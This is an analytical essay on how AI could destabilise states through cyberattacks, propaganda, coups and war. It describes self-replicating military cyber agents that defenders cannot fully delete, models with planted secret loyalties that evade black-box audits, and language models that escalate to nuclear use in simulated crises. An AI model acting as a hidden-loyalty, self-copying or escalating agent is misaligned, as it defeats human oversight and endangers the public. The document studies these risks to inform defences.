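Much of what the players asked for does not exist yet. In every run they wanted to shut down dangerous machines selectively, but they doubted that the government knew which machines were vulnerable or could get the manufacturers, many of them foreign, to cooperate in time. They also wanted a back channel to China, a way to examine an unfamiliar AI model quickly, and backups for finance, food and health care. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two runs they discussed the public's role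 but could not agree. Some wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others thought this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

Many players in RAND's exercise thought that an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible. Their view is weak evidence about the real world, because the scenario had already spread the agents across the global network before the players could act. The designers emphasised loss of control because of its potential scale, though they accepted that nobody knows what form it would take. An exercise like this can reveal that two plans conflict or that an agency lacks a tool it would need, but not how likely the attack is or whether the missing tools would have worked. RAND plans further runs in which players may have some of those tools.

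The real attacks of autumn 2026 were many separate intrusions, often for data or money, rather than one coordinated attack, and there were many suspected culprits. A security researcher cited by Anderson and colleagues attributes many of the Japanese attacks to Russian-speaking criminal groups, some of which may be working with North Korean hackers. The FBI named no culprits in its December warning. This uncertainty does not slow repairs much, because a company fixes the same vulnerability whoever exploited it, but it matters far more when a government is deciding whether to retaliate.

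It can be unclear whether an attack is even happening. Skinner notes that widespread outages hit American agencies in the weeks before the FBI's warning, and that officials attributed most of them to technical faults. A government expecting an attack could easily have blamed the outages on one.

### Military software that nobody can switch off

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes more concretely how something like RAND's second turn might happen. It defines a military AI cyber agent as a fully autonomous AI system that plans and carries out cyber operations. Dubber and Lazar expect states to build such agents long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

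They argue that states would design the agents to attack an enemy's electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening to cut these off is a useful means of coercion. An agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government that built it. This would appeal especially to smaller countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Competition would push states to deploy agents before testing them properly.

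The second part of the argument is that a mistake could become hard to contain. Dubber and Lazar compare a robot tank that escapes control to an industrial accident, because it soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. Software doesn't have these limits, and an agent could copy itself to computers in many countries and split its work between them. Any surviving copy could replace the ones that defenders delete, so defenders would have to find every copy, and they could never be sure they had found them all.

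Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. They thought its weakest capability was autonomous decision-making in the last stage of an attack, once the agent is inside the target system. That weakness is probably smaller now, given the AI Security Institute's test results and the cases in which AI models have reached real systems during security tests.

They also answer three objections. The first is that AI agents are too fragile to work unsupervised. They reply that computer networks follow strict rules and are easier to interpret than a battlefield, and that WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple self-spreading programs, did over $14 billion of damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. The second is that the copying would attract attention. They reply that thieves have often removed hundreds of gigabytes of data without anyone noticing in time. The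 third is that a treaty would work. They doubt this because cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state that reveals one to inspectors makes it useless.

The 2017 outbreaks support only part of Dubber and Lazar's case. They show that crude software can spread around the world and cause very expensive damage, but no state collapsed, and the damage ended. The crucial claim, that an AI agent would persist where those programs did not, is much less certain. A capable model needs powerful hardware, and Dubber and Lazar accept that running one across scattered, unreliable computers would make it slow and easier to spot. They call these engineering problems that a well-funded state could solve within a few years. That may be right, but defenders could use the same years to separate critical networks from one another and restore manual controls, as the paper recommends.

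### Attacks on public information

A government also needs people to agree on some basic facts, such as who won an election. AI could overload the people who defend those facts, much as it overloads repair teams. Propaganda used to need writers who knew the local language and politics. A language model can now do the writing and argue with thousands of people at once, while journalists and election officials check claims slowly. Correcting a false belief is also harder than restoring a server from a backup. But people have limited time to read and watch, so the attention propaganda gets will not grow in proportion to its volume.

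The best experiments find that AI can change political opinions, at least for a while. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for video advertisements. The one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

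*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual made little difference. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, people who initially opposed a position moved about 25 points towards it.

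These are large effects for political persuasion, but the researchers recruited people who agreed to have the conversation. A hostile government would have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. If it reached 2 per cent of the electorate and moved each of them by 3.9 points, the average shift across the electorate would be less than 0.1 points. If it moved each of them by 25 points, the average shift would be 0.5 points, which might matter in a very close election. However, a shift on an opinion scale does not necessarily change how someone votes.

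### Whether any of this has destabilised a state

So far, AI-driven attacks have not exceeded a government's ability to respond. The Japanese leaks exposed about 260 million personal records, more than twice the country's population, but a leak of customer data does not stop a government from collecting taxes or running its courts. Neither the British nor the American warnings describe a government that has lost the ability to keep order or command obedience.

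Most attackers may not want to bring down a state. Criminals who live on ransoms need victims who can still pay. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI will probably make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. A government at war, or a military AI agent like the one Dubber and Lazar describe, is more likely to have a motive to wreck a country's infrastructure.

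The attacks could still get much worse. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. A backlog could also be forming in Japan without appearing in the Japanese figures, which count breaches when companies report them, but not how many remain unresolved. Japan, Britain and the United States are rich countries with many specialists. In a poorer country with only a handful, new breaches would outpace repairs at a much lower level of attack.

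## How a small group could use AI and robots to seize a state

To rule a country, a group needs soldiers, police and officials who obey it. In an AI-enabled coup, AI would replace many of them.

### Why a coup needs other people

Coup leaders often start with only a small part of the armed forces, and about half of all attempts fail. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh tried to explain why some succeed, using a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. According to a review of the book, Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him that they joined whichever side they expected to win, and that their politics had little to do with the choice. Singh therefore rejects the idea that a coup is a sort of election, in which officers back the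 side they agree with. He also rejects the idea that it is a battle, which the more skilful side wins, because both sides want to govern the country afterwards and so avoid all-out fighting.

Game theorists call a coup a coordination game, because each person's best choice depends on what they think everyone else will choose. Even officers who hate a government will defend it if they expect their colleagues to do the same. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, for example by seizing a radio station and announcing that the army supports them. According to Australian Outlook, Singh calls this "making a fact". Opponents of a coup can use the same tactic. The Soviet plotters of 1991 had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side spread the story that troops were deserting the plotters. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, and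 called off the attack on parliament.

Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. In Japan in 1936, some senior officers seemed ready to back a revolt until the emperor ordered them to crush it. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station, but the president reached the public through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that a 1967 plot in Ghana collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, which suggests that loyalty can beat clever messaging. Singh's theory is probably right about how undecided officers behave, but it gives too little weight to people who have already decided. On either view, a plot fails if enough people refuse to go along with it.

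### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought set out the main argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). They identify three dangers: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to very powerful AI. Davidson explained the reasoning at length in an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

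The first route mostly suits a head of state. Davidson distinguishes a military coup from an executive coup, in which someone already in office gradually removes the checks on their own power, so there may be no single day on which the coup happens. Established democracies have resisted military coups well, but Venezuela went from a healthy democracy to authoritarian rule through an executive coup. In Davidson's example, tension with China leads the United States to rush AI into its armed forces. The president insists that military AI should be under the commander-in-chief's control, as weapons always have been. Critics point out that this would make a coup possible, but the president has enough supporters to push the policy through. Later the president starts to ignore the courts and Congress, uses robots to clear protesters from the streets, and replaces officials who object with AI systems.

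A group that commands a loyal robot army does not need a brilliant AI strategist to seize a state, because the plan is obvious. The takeover may even begin legally. Davidson thinks the American constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control of the military, but it was not written with robot soldiers in mind, and he is not confident that its text forbids a robot army that obeys one person.

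Secret loyalties in AI models are more useful to people who lack official authority. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) uses the term only for loyalties that someone has built in on purpose. The people most likely to do this are senior staff at AI companies, who have access to the training process, and foreign governments with agents inside those companies. The altered model would behave normally while businesses, ministries and the armed forces came to depend on it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a LessWrong post, argues that the danger becomes serious once AI systems can train their successors, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on. In a later crisis, the loyal systems would act for whoever they secretly served while everyone else was still working out who was in charge.

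A company could attempt this kind of coup. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over its own country, and he gives two reasons. The weapons need soldiers, whom the company does not command, and governments buy from several manufacturers, who would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would not need soldiers, and a company would not need to conspire with the others if its AI designed or ran most of those weapons.

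In the third route, a few people in a government or an AI company have a system far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and they keep it from their opponents. Davidson is less sure that this would be enough by itself. He expects the group to use its advantage mainly to get loyal AI into the government and army, which leads back to the other two routes. In a more speculative version, the group gets approval for a secret military research project, and its automated factories build an army of drones that the regular forces never control. This would require AI that can design and manufacture new weapons very quickly.

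Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups as the second most important AI risk, after takeover by AI itself. One of his reasons is that very few people want to kill everyone with an engineered virus, while plenty of powerful people want more power, and some of them will control advanced AI by default. This is a good argument that someone would have the motive and access to attempt a coup, but a much weaker one that the defences would fail.

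### What robots would add

Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and the fear that they will refuse has stopped coups. Replacing them with robots that obey whoever holds the command codes removes that risk for the plotters. The plotters can also bluff more convincingly, because other officers know that the robots will not change sides.

This is why Davidson thinks a plot might need only about a tenth of the armed forces, provided the rest do nothing. A simple model shows how a small loyal force could be enough. Suppose each human unit joins once it sees that a certain share of all forces is with the plotters. The readiest unit needs to see 10 per cent, the most cautious needs 60 per cent, and the others are spread evenly between. If robots loyal to the plotters make up a share r of all forces, and the plotters currently have a share s between 10 and 60 per cent, their next share is

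s′ = r + (1 − r) × (s − 0.1) / 0.5

With robots at 9 per cent, no human unit joins and the coup fails. With robots at 11 per cent, the most willing units join and bring the total to about 13 per cent. This persuades more units to join, and the total rises to 16, 22, 32, 50, 81 and finally 100 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. If even the readiest unit would act only after 30 per cent of the forces had joined, no unit would follow a robot force of 11 per cent. A similar effect may explain why military coups are so rare in established democracies, where soldiers strongly expect one another to obey the law. Davidson's figure of a tenth is enough if the other robots stay idle in a constitutional crisis, but not if they defend the lawful government.

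If nearly all the armed forces were robots under one command, the plotters would not need to persuade anyone. They would also find it easier to hold on to power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to more democratic rule because so much of society was unhappy with it. A regime with robot police and AI officials would depend less on its citizens' cooperation.

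### How far robots have replaced soldiers

The best evidence comes from Ukraine, which has used ground robots on a very large scale. Its defence ministry counted 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). Костенко's *Абсолютний рекорд* ("Absolute record", 2026) reports a record of more than 31,000 in October, over four times the January total. A battalion commander estimated that robots handled about 80 per cent of frontline logistics in Ukraine's Third Army Corps, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). This is only one officer's estimate, and other units may be far behind.

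Ground robots fight less often than they carry ammunition and wounded soldiers, and with mixed results. In April, Ukraine announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry, which bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine seizes Russian position without using soldiers in a battlefield first* (2026) described as a first. One robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. But when Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian lines in the autumn, Russian drones defeated them, as Axe (2026) reported in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*.

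Flying drones are much more developed as weapons than ground robots, but they cannot occupy a building or guard a prisoner, so a coup needs people or other machines for those tasks. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, predicted that units using ground robots could need up to 30 per cent fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026, and perhaps 80 per cent fewer eventually. RAND's commentary *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (April 2026) predicts that ground robots will have their greatest effect in support roles for the foreseeable future. Both predictions could be right, because a robot that delivers supplies frees a soldier without replacing one in combat.

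A robot without a soldier on board may still have a human operator. The Lowy Institute describes three Russian soldiers who surrendered in January to a ground robot piloted remotely by a Ukrainian. This matters for a coup because an operator can refuse an order, though attacking people through a screen may be psychologically easier than doing so in person.

Self-driving robots are only starting to appear at the front in Ukraine. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes one that drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, though soldiers had scanned the route beforehand and the crew watched for mines and Russian drones. In December, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) covered a longer mission, which the manufacturer calls the world's first of its kind. In both cases AI did the driving, but driving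 a known route is very different from deciding whom to shoot.

Robots may be more useful in a coup than their battlefield performance suggests, because unarmed protesters in a capital city have no attack drones and the roads are better. But a robot that clears a square must deal with people at close range without causing a massacre that turns the rest of the army against the plotters. The evidence from Ukraine suggests that robots could already reduce the number of willing people a coup needs, but could not yet replace them entirely.

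### Whether auditors can find a secret loyalty

Researchers can give a model a simple secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) made versions of an open model that encouraged users who already held extreme views to take harmful action to benefit one politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that were not.

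Auditors who could only talk to the models rarely detected their hidden loyalty to a politician. Those who did not know whom the models served found nothing with any of five standard techniques, even if they knew what triggered the loyalty. Once they knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 per cent of attempts on the three main models, and in 3 per cent or zero in other versions of the experiment. Inspecting the training data worked better. It identified suspicious examples even when they were a small part of the data, though it produced more false alarms as those examples became rarer.

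Even a 10 per cent success rate is useful, because an auditor can try many times. If each attempt were independent, 30 attempts would give a 96 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, but the calculation suggests that a list of suspects would help a lot. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are only about 25 high-priority suspects, mostly political leaders and AI executives, or 500 to 2,000 if auditors include all technical insiders.

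*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of 56 models, each hiding one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country. An AI auditor identified the hidden behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation and 58 per cent with its best tool. It did worse on the models trained most thoroughly against confessing. The test was generous, as the auditor could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. However, the auditor was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

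These experiments show that a model can pass an audit while hiding a loyalty, but not that anyone could hide the kind of loyalty a model would need to run a coup. The models in Lamerton and Roger's study were small, and their loyalty affected only what they told certain users. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats as an open question whether current methods could create a model that looks for opportunities on its own to serve whoever it is loyal to. A more capable model might also be better at hiding its loyalty.

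In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended, so it does not fit the definition of a secret loyalty. But it shows that a model can favour its owner without the company announcing it, although the public noticed quickly in this case.

### Who controls military AI: the Pentagon and Anthropic

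A dispute over whose limits a military AI should obey has already reached the American courts. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

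*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that the government was unconstitutionally punishing Anthropic for its speech through a parallel designation under a different law. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

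Nobody in this case has attempted a coup, but the company's and the government's positions each guard against a different kind. A government that depends on a company's model has reason to worry that the company could change how the model behaves, as it might in a corporate coup. If the government removes every limit the company sets, it also removes one obstacle to an executive coup. Davidson argues that no single person, whether a chief executive or a president, should be able to direct military AI without independent checks.

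The case also shows that a supplier's refusal is a fairly weak safeguard, because a government can penalise the supplier and buy from a competitor. But the dispute became public and two courts examined it, so it is very different from a scenario in which a president quietly acquires a loyal robot army.

### What could stop an AI-enabled coup

A would-be dictator in an established democracy would face courts, a legislature, regional governments, the press and a large public. These institutions have a good record of stopping military coups. Davidson replies that elected leaders can weaken them one at a time, and that the army's unwillingness to help has often been the final barrier. That barrier remains because the armies of the major democracies still consist overwhelmingly of people.

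Military procurement is slow, which gives those institutions time to object. Davidson thinks a race with China could speed it up, and Ukraine's growing use of ground robots shows how fast an army can adopt new machines. But Ukraine is fighting for survival, and a country at peace would probably take much longer. The more worrying possibility is that a leader equips only a few units near the capital with robots, which would take far less time than automating a whole army and might be enough to start the kind of cascade in the threshold model.

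Robots also need people to charge, arm and repair them, and those people could go on strike or sabotage the machines, just as soldiers can refuse to fight. But a coup can succeed or fail within a day or two, and a robot that starts fully charged and armed might not need a mechanic before then. Relying on these workers is therefore a bigger problem for a regime that has to hold power for years than for plotters trying to seize it. Both would rely on them less if robots could maintain one another.

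Buying AI from several companies would make secret loyalties much harder to exploit. A plotter who had corrupted one company's model would probably not have corrupted the others, so models from different companies could check each other's work. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* recommends this, but says one company will more likely than not pull far ahead, leaving no equally capable model to check its work. Buying from several companies would also do little to stop a president who openly orders all of them to build systems that obey the president.

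AI systems that refuse illegal orders would address that case more directly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree that AI must not help with coups, and want military AI in particular to follow the law. If it did, robots could be harder to misuse than soldiers, who may obey out of fear. One serious difficulty is that the law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis, when rival officials may each claim to be in charge, and a robot that does nothing when in doubt could help the plotters. Another is that whoever controls the robots' training could remove their tendency to refuse, so this safeguard also requires checks on the people who can change it.

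The proposed safeguards work against different routes:

| Safeguard | Leader with openly loyal AI | Secret loyalty | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several AI suppliers | Weak, if all must obey the same leader | Strong, if the models are similarly capable | Strong, if none is far ahead |
| AI that refuses illegal orders | Strong, if the leader cannot retrain it | Weak, since the hidden training may override it | Useful, if the group cannot remove it |
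| Audits of models and training data | Useful for confirming whom the AI obeys | Useful, but current audits miss many cases | Weak, since the AI may have no hidden loyalty |
| Sharing powerful AI with courts, legislatures and other agencies | Useful, but cannot stop armed robots by itself | Weak, if they all share the corrupted model | Strong |

Audits depend on trustworthy tools. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that someone with access to the training process could also corrupt the AI that monitors it, and advises governments to get their testing tools and the models they test from different sources. It also recommends that companies restrict and check everyone's access to training, including executives'. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the research paper behind the agenda, argues that defenders have an advantage because every secret loyalty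 serves a particular person or group, so auditors know what to look for.

Secret loyalties might be easier to prevent than other hidden aims, because a human has to put them there. That person may leave a record of the instructions they gave an AI research assistant, and a company that catches the culprit can lock them out and retrain the model. These defences are weaker if the culprit runs the company, or is a foreign intelligence service that can try again with another insider.

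## How AI could make war between states more likely

War can break a state that would have survived unemployment, hackers and plotters, and AI could make war more likely in two ways. A state that expects a rival to gain a lasting lead through AI has a reason to attack while it still can, even if every leader is calm and well informed. With automated forces, mistakes could also turn a small clash into a war before leaders on either side understand what is happening.

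### Why a state might attack before its rival gets ahead

The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard account in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon gave three reasons why rational leaders might still not reach it. First, each side may know things about its own strength that the other does not, and have a reason to bluff. Second, what they are fighting over may be impossible to divide, though he thought this rarely mattered. The third reason, which matters most for AI, is that a side that is about to become stronger may be unable to commit to honouring the deal later.

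Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. B has an even chance of winning a war now, and war would cost each side 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each of them, so both prefer any settlement that gives B between 0.4 and 0.6. Now suppose that A's AI programme will soon raise A's chance of winning to 0.9. A could then get 0.8 by fighting and would refuse any settlement worth less, which leaves B with at most 0.2. War now is worth 0.4 to B, so B prefers to fight now. A would promise B half the prize for ever to avoid this war, but B has no reason to think A will keep the promise once A is much stronger.

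In general, B does better by attacking if

p₁ − p₂ > cA + cB

where p₁ is B's chance of winning now, p₂ is its chance later, and cA and cB are the two sides' costs of war. Here B's chance falls by 0.4 and the costs add up to only 0.2.

This leaves out what B gains before A's lead arrives. A could avoid war by letting B have the whole prize until then, but with these numbers that only works if the waiting period accounts for at least a quarter of the prize's total value. A slow shift in power therefore leaves more room for a peaceful deal than a sudden one, but many people who worry about AI expect the shift to be sudden.

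### What would make waiting the better choice

Changing a single assumption can overturn the result. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, given that A and B would split the prize evenly if A's lead never appeared.

| | Value to B of war now | Value to B of waiting | B's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is certain to gain the lead | 0.4 | At most 0.2 | War |
| A has a one-in-five chance of gaining it | 0.4 | About 0.44 | Waiting |
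| War costs each side 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 0 | Up to 0.6 | Waiting |
| A can guarantee B half the prize | 0.4 | 0.5 | Waiting |

With the original costs, B should attack only if it thinks the chance of a lasting lead for A is above about one in three. That standard is hard to meet, because B would have to predict how far A's AI will advance, how quickly A's army will adopt it and whether B could catch up.

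Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that the United States and China would fight a war like this. The damage to each country from a nuclear exchange would far outweigh almost any gain. AI might weaken this deterrent if it could find missile submarines or greatly improve missile defences. But the attacker would still face a country with working nuclear weapons, so it would have a strong reason to look for an option short of war.

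Credible agreements are harder. Inspectors can count large data centres, but a country could make a big advance in algorithms without building anything visible.

Leaders seem to follow Fearon's logic sometimes, mostly against targets that cannot hit back hard. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and expected to lose that position, yet it did not attack the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, but decided against it.

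### Sabotage as a substitute for war

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that rival states would sabotage each other's AI projects. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as having hackers or insiders spoil a training run. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to bombing them. The paper argues that the threat of these attacks would deter any state from making the bid. It recommends that governments make these steps clear in advance and build data centres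 away from cities.

In the example, sabotage lets B make A's lead less likely with smaller losses than war, but B will prefer it to war only if it works well. If sabotage lowers B's payoff by 0.05 and cuts the chance of a lead from certainty to one in ten, waiting is worth about 0.42, slightly more than war. If it only cuts the chance to one in two, waiting is worth 0.30 and B still prefers to fight.

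There are good reasons to doubt it would work that well. A nuclear attack is obvious, but B might not notice a decisive AI project until too late, or might attack a harmless one. A's engineers would still have their knowledge after a data centre was destroyed, and A could copy the model elsewhere or spread the training across many sites. The last step is also an attack on another country's territory, and A might not wait for that step before retaliating. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players who blamed China for a cyberattack already regarded the attack as an act of war.

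I expect rivals to try sabotage whether or not anyone adopts the proposal, since spying and hacking take few resources and are easy to deny. I am much less confident that the proposal would keep the peace.

### Attacks on the front-runner in simulated AI races

The best-documented games on this question are those of Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies, usually American and Chinese, racing to build extremely advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides what AI research to fund, and it can keep either secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

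In quite a few games, the team or alliance in second place attacked the leader, often by hacking, to stop it from finishing. Some games ended in military conflict, and a few in the use of nuclear weapons. Conflict never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a strong reason to rush.

Only a few games produced a deal to slow down or to develop the AI jointly. When the facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, at least one team with a large AI programme usually chose to cheat. This is Fearon's commitment problem. The facilitators also observed that building up cyber forces was more destabilising than building up conventional ones, perhaps because teams could do it in secret, which fits Fearon's point about private information.

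These games are weak evidence of how often real states would attack. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in a standard written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from groups with an interest in AI, including AI companies, student societies and conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. The rules also reward teams for winning the race, and players who attack in the closing minutes don't suffer the retaliation as people in a real country would. I think this last problem is serious, because the attacks and broken agreements tended to come at the end.

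In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that, after their experience as facilitators, they had become significantly more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

### When automated forces act faster than leaders can judge

Under the second mechanism, a war could start without anyone wanting one. Suppose two fleets of armed drones meet near a disputed border, and one fires because its software mistakes a turn for an attack. The other fires back, and each side's systems call in support. If each exchange takes 20 seconds and leaders need ten minutes to find out what happened, 30 exchanges will have taken place before they can decide whether to stop. Either government could make its forces respond more slowly, but it would then risk losing them to a faster enemy.

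Stock markets have had a similar problem. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent before prices mostly recovered, all within an hour. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, but no equivalent authority can impose a pause on two opposing armies.

According to RBC's *Economist предупредил о риске войн, которые люди не успеют остановить* (2026) ("The Economist warned of the risk of wars that people will not have time to stop"), The Economist warned in December 2026 that robotic military systems could make decisions faster than people can assess the consequences, so a clash between two armies using AI might escalate out of control. A guest interviewed by the podcast host Rodriguez said that nobody has a good answer to how to end a war fought at superhuman speed.

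Autonomous weapons have already killed people. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by drones that their operators could no longer control. The drones used AI to look for fuel canisters near a petrol station. One miscalculated its path and killed three civilians who were running for shelter, which Moffett calls the first reported case of lethal autonomous weapons being used against civilians. But these drones were finding targets in a war that people had started years earlier, and they had no power to widen it. This mechanism needs automated systems on both sides that can respond to each other without permission.

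A RAND wargame comes closer to testing this. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a game set in a future East Asian crisis, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This is only one game. Machines can also make a crisis less dangerous. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people seemed disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have gone ahead if the aircraft had carried a crew.

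AI can also mislead people who have plenty of time. Earlier in 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the story to CNN, which cited four anonymous sources. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, adds that military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake, and that one source thought it "almost started a war". How the analyst used the AI and who caught the error are not public.

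Keating thinks this was probably a case of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's reports and overlook problems it has not flagged. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told him that bad analysts have always failed to question their data. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from. The incident is better evidence of this problem than of machines escaping human control. It also shows that people could still stop the process, though apparently with little time to spare.

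### How language models behave in simulated crises

Governments might also ask language models for advice in a crisis, so researchers have tested what the models would recommend. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play the leaders of eight fictional countries. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

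Unlike most such tests, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people. It gave several models and 214 national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts', but differed on important individual actions, and some models were more aggressive, depending on their instructions. The broad similarity suggests that some of the escalation in these tests may come from the scenarios rather than from AI.

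Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, although some reduced their violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This is worrying because both mechanisms put leaders under time pressure.

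Schneider, one of the researchers behind *Human vs. Machine*, has noticed the same tendency. Common Dreams quotes her as saying "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", a Cold War general known for his enthusiasm for nuclear weapons. She does not know why. The books and articles about crises that the models learned from may focus on those that got worse. Or the models may treat the exercise as a game in which nobody dies. If so, they might be more careful in a real crisis, but it would be rash to rely on that. Developers have released much stronger models since Payne's tests, and these may behave differently.

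### AI in nuclear command today

No nuclear power is publicly known to let AI decide whether to launch. In 2024, the United States and China jointly stated that people should keep control of that decision. The publicly known uses of AI support the decision, such as processing warning data, analysing intelligence and planning. General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded American nuclear forces, said that year that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. The details are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much a warning or a recommendation already depends on AI.

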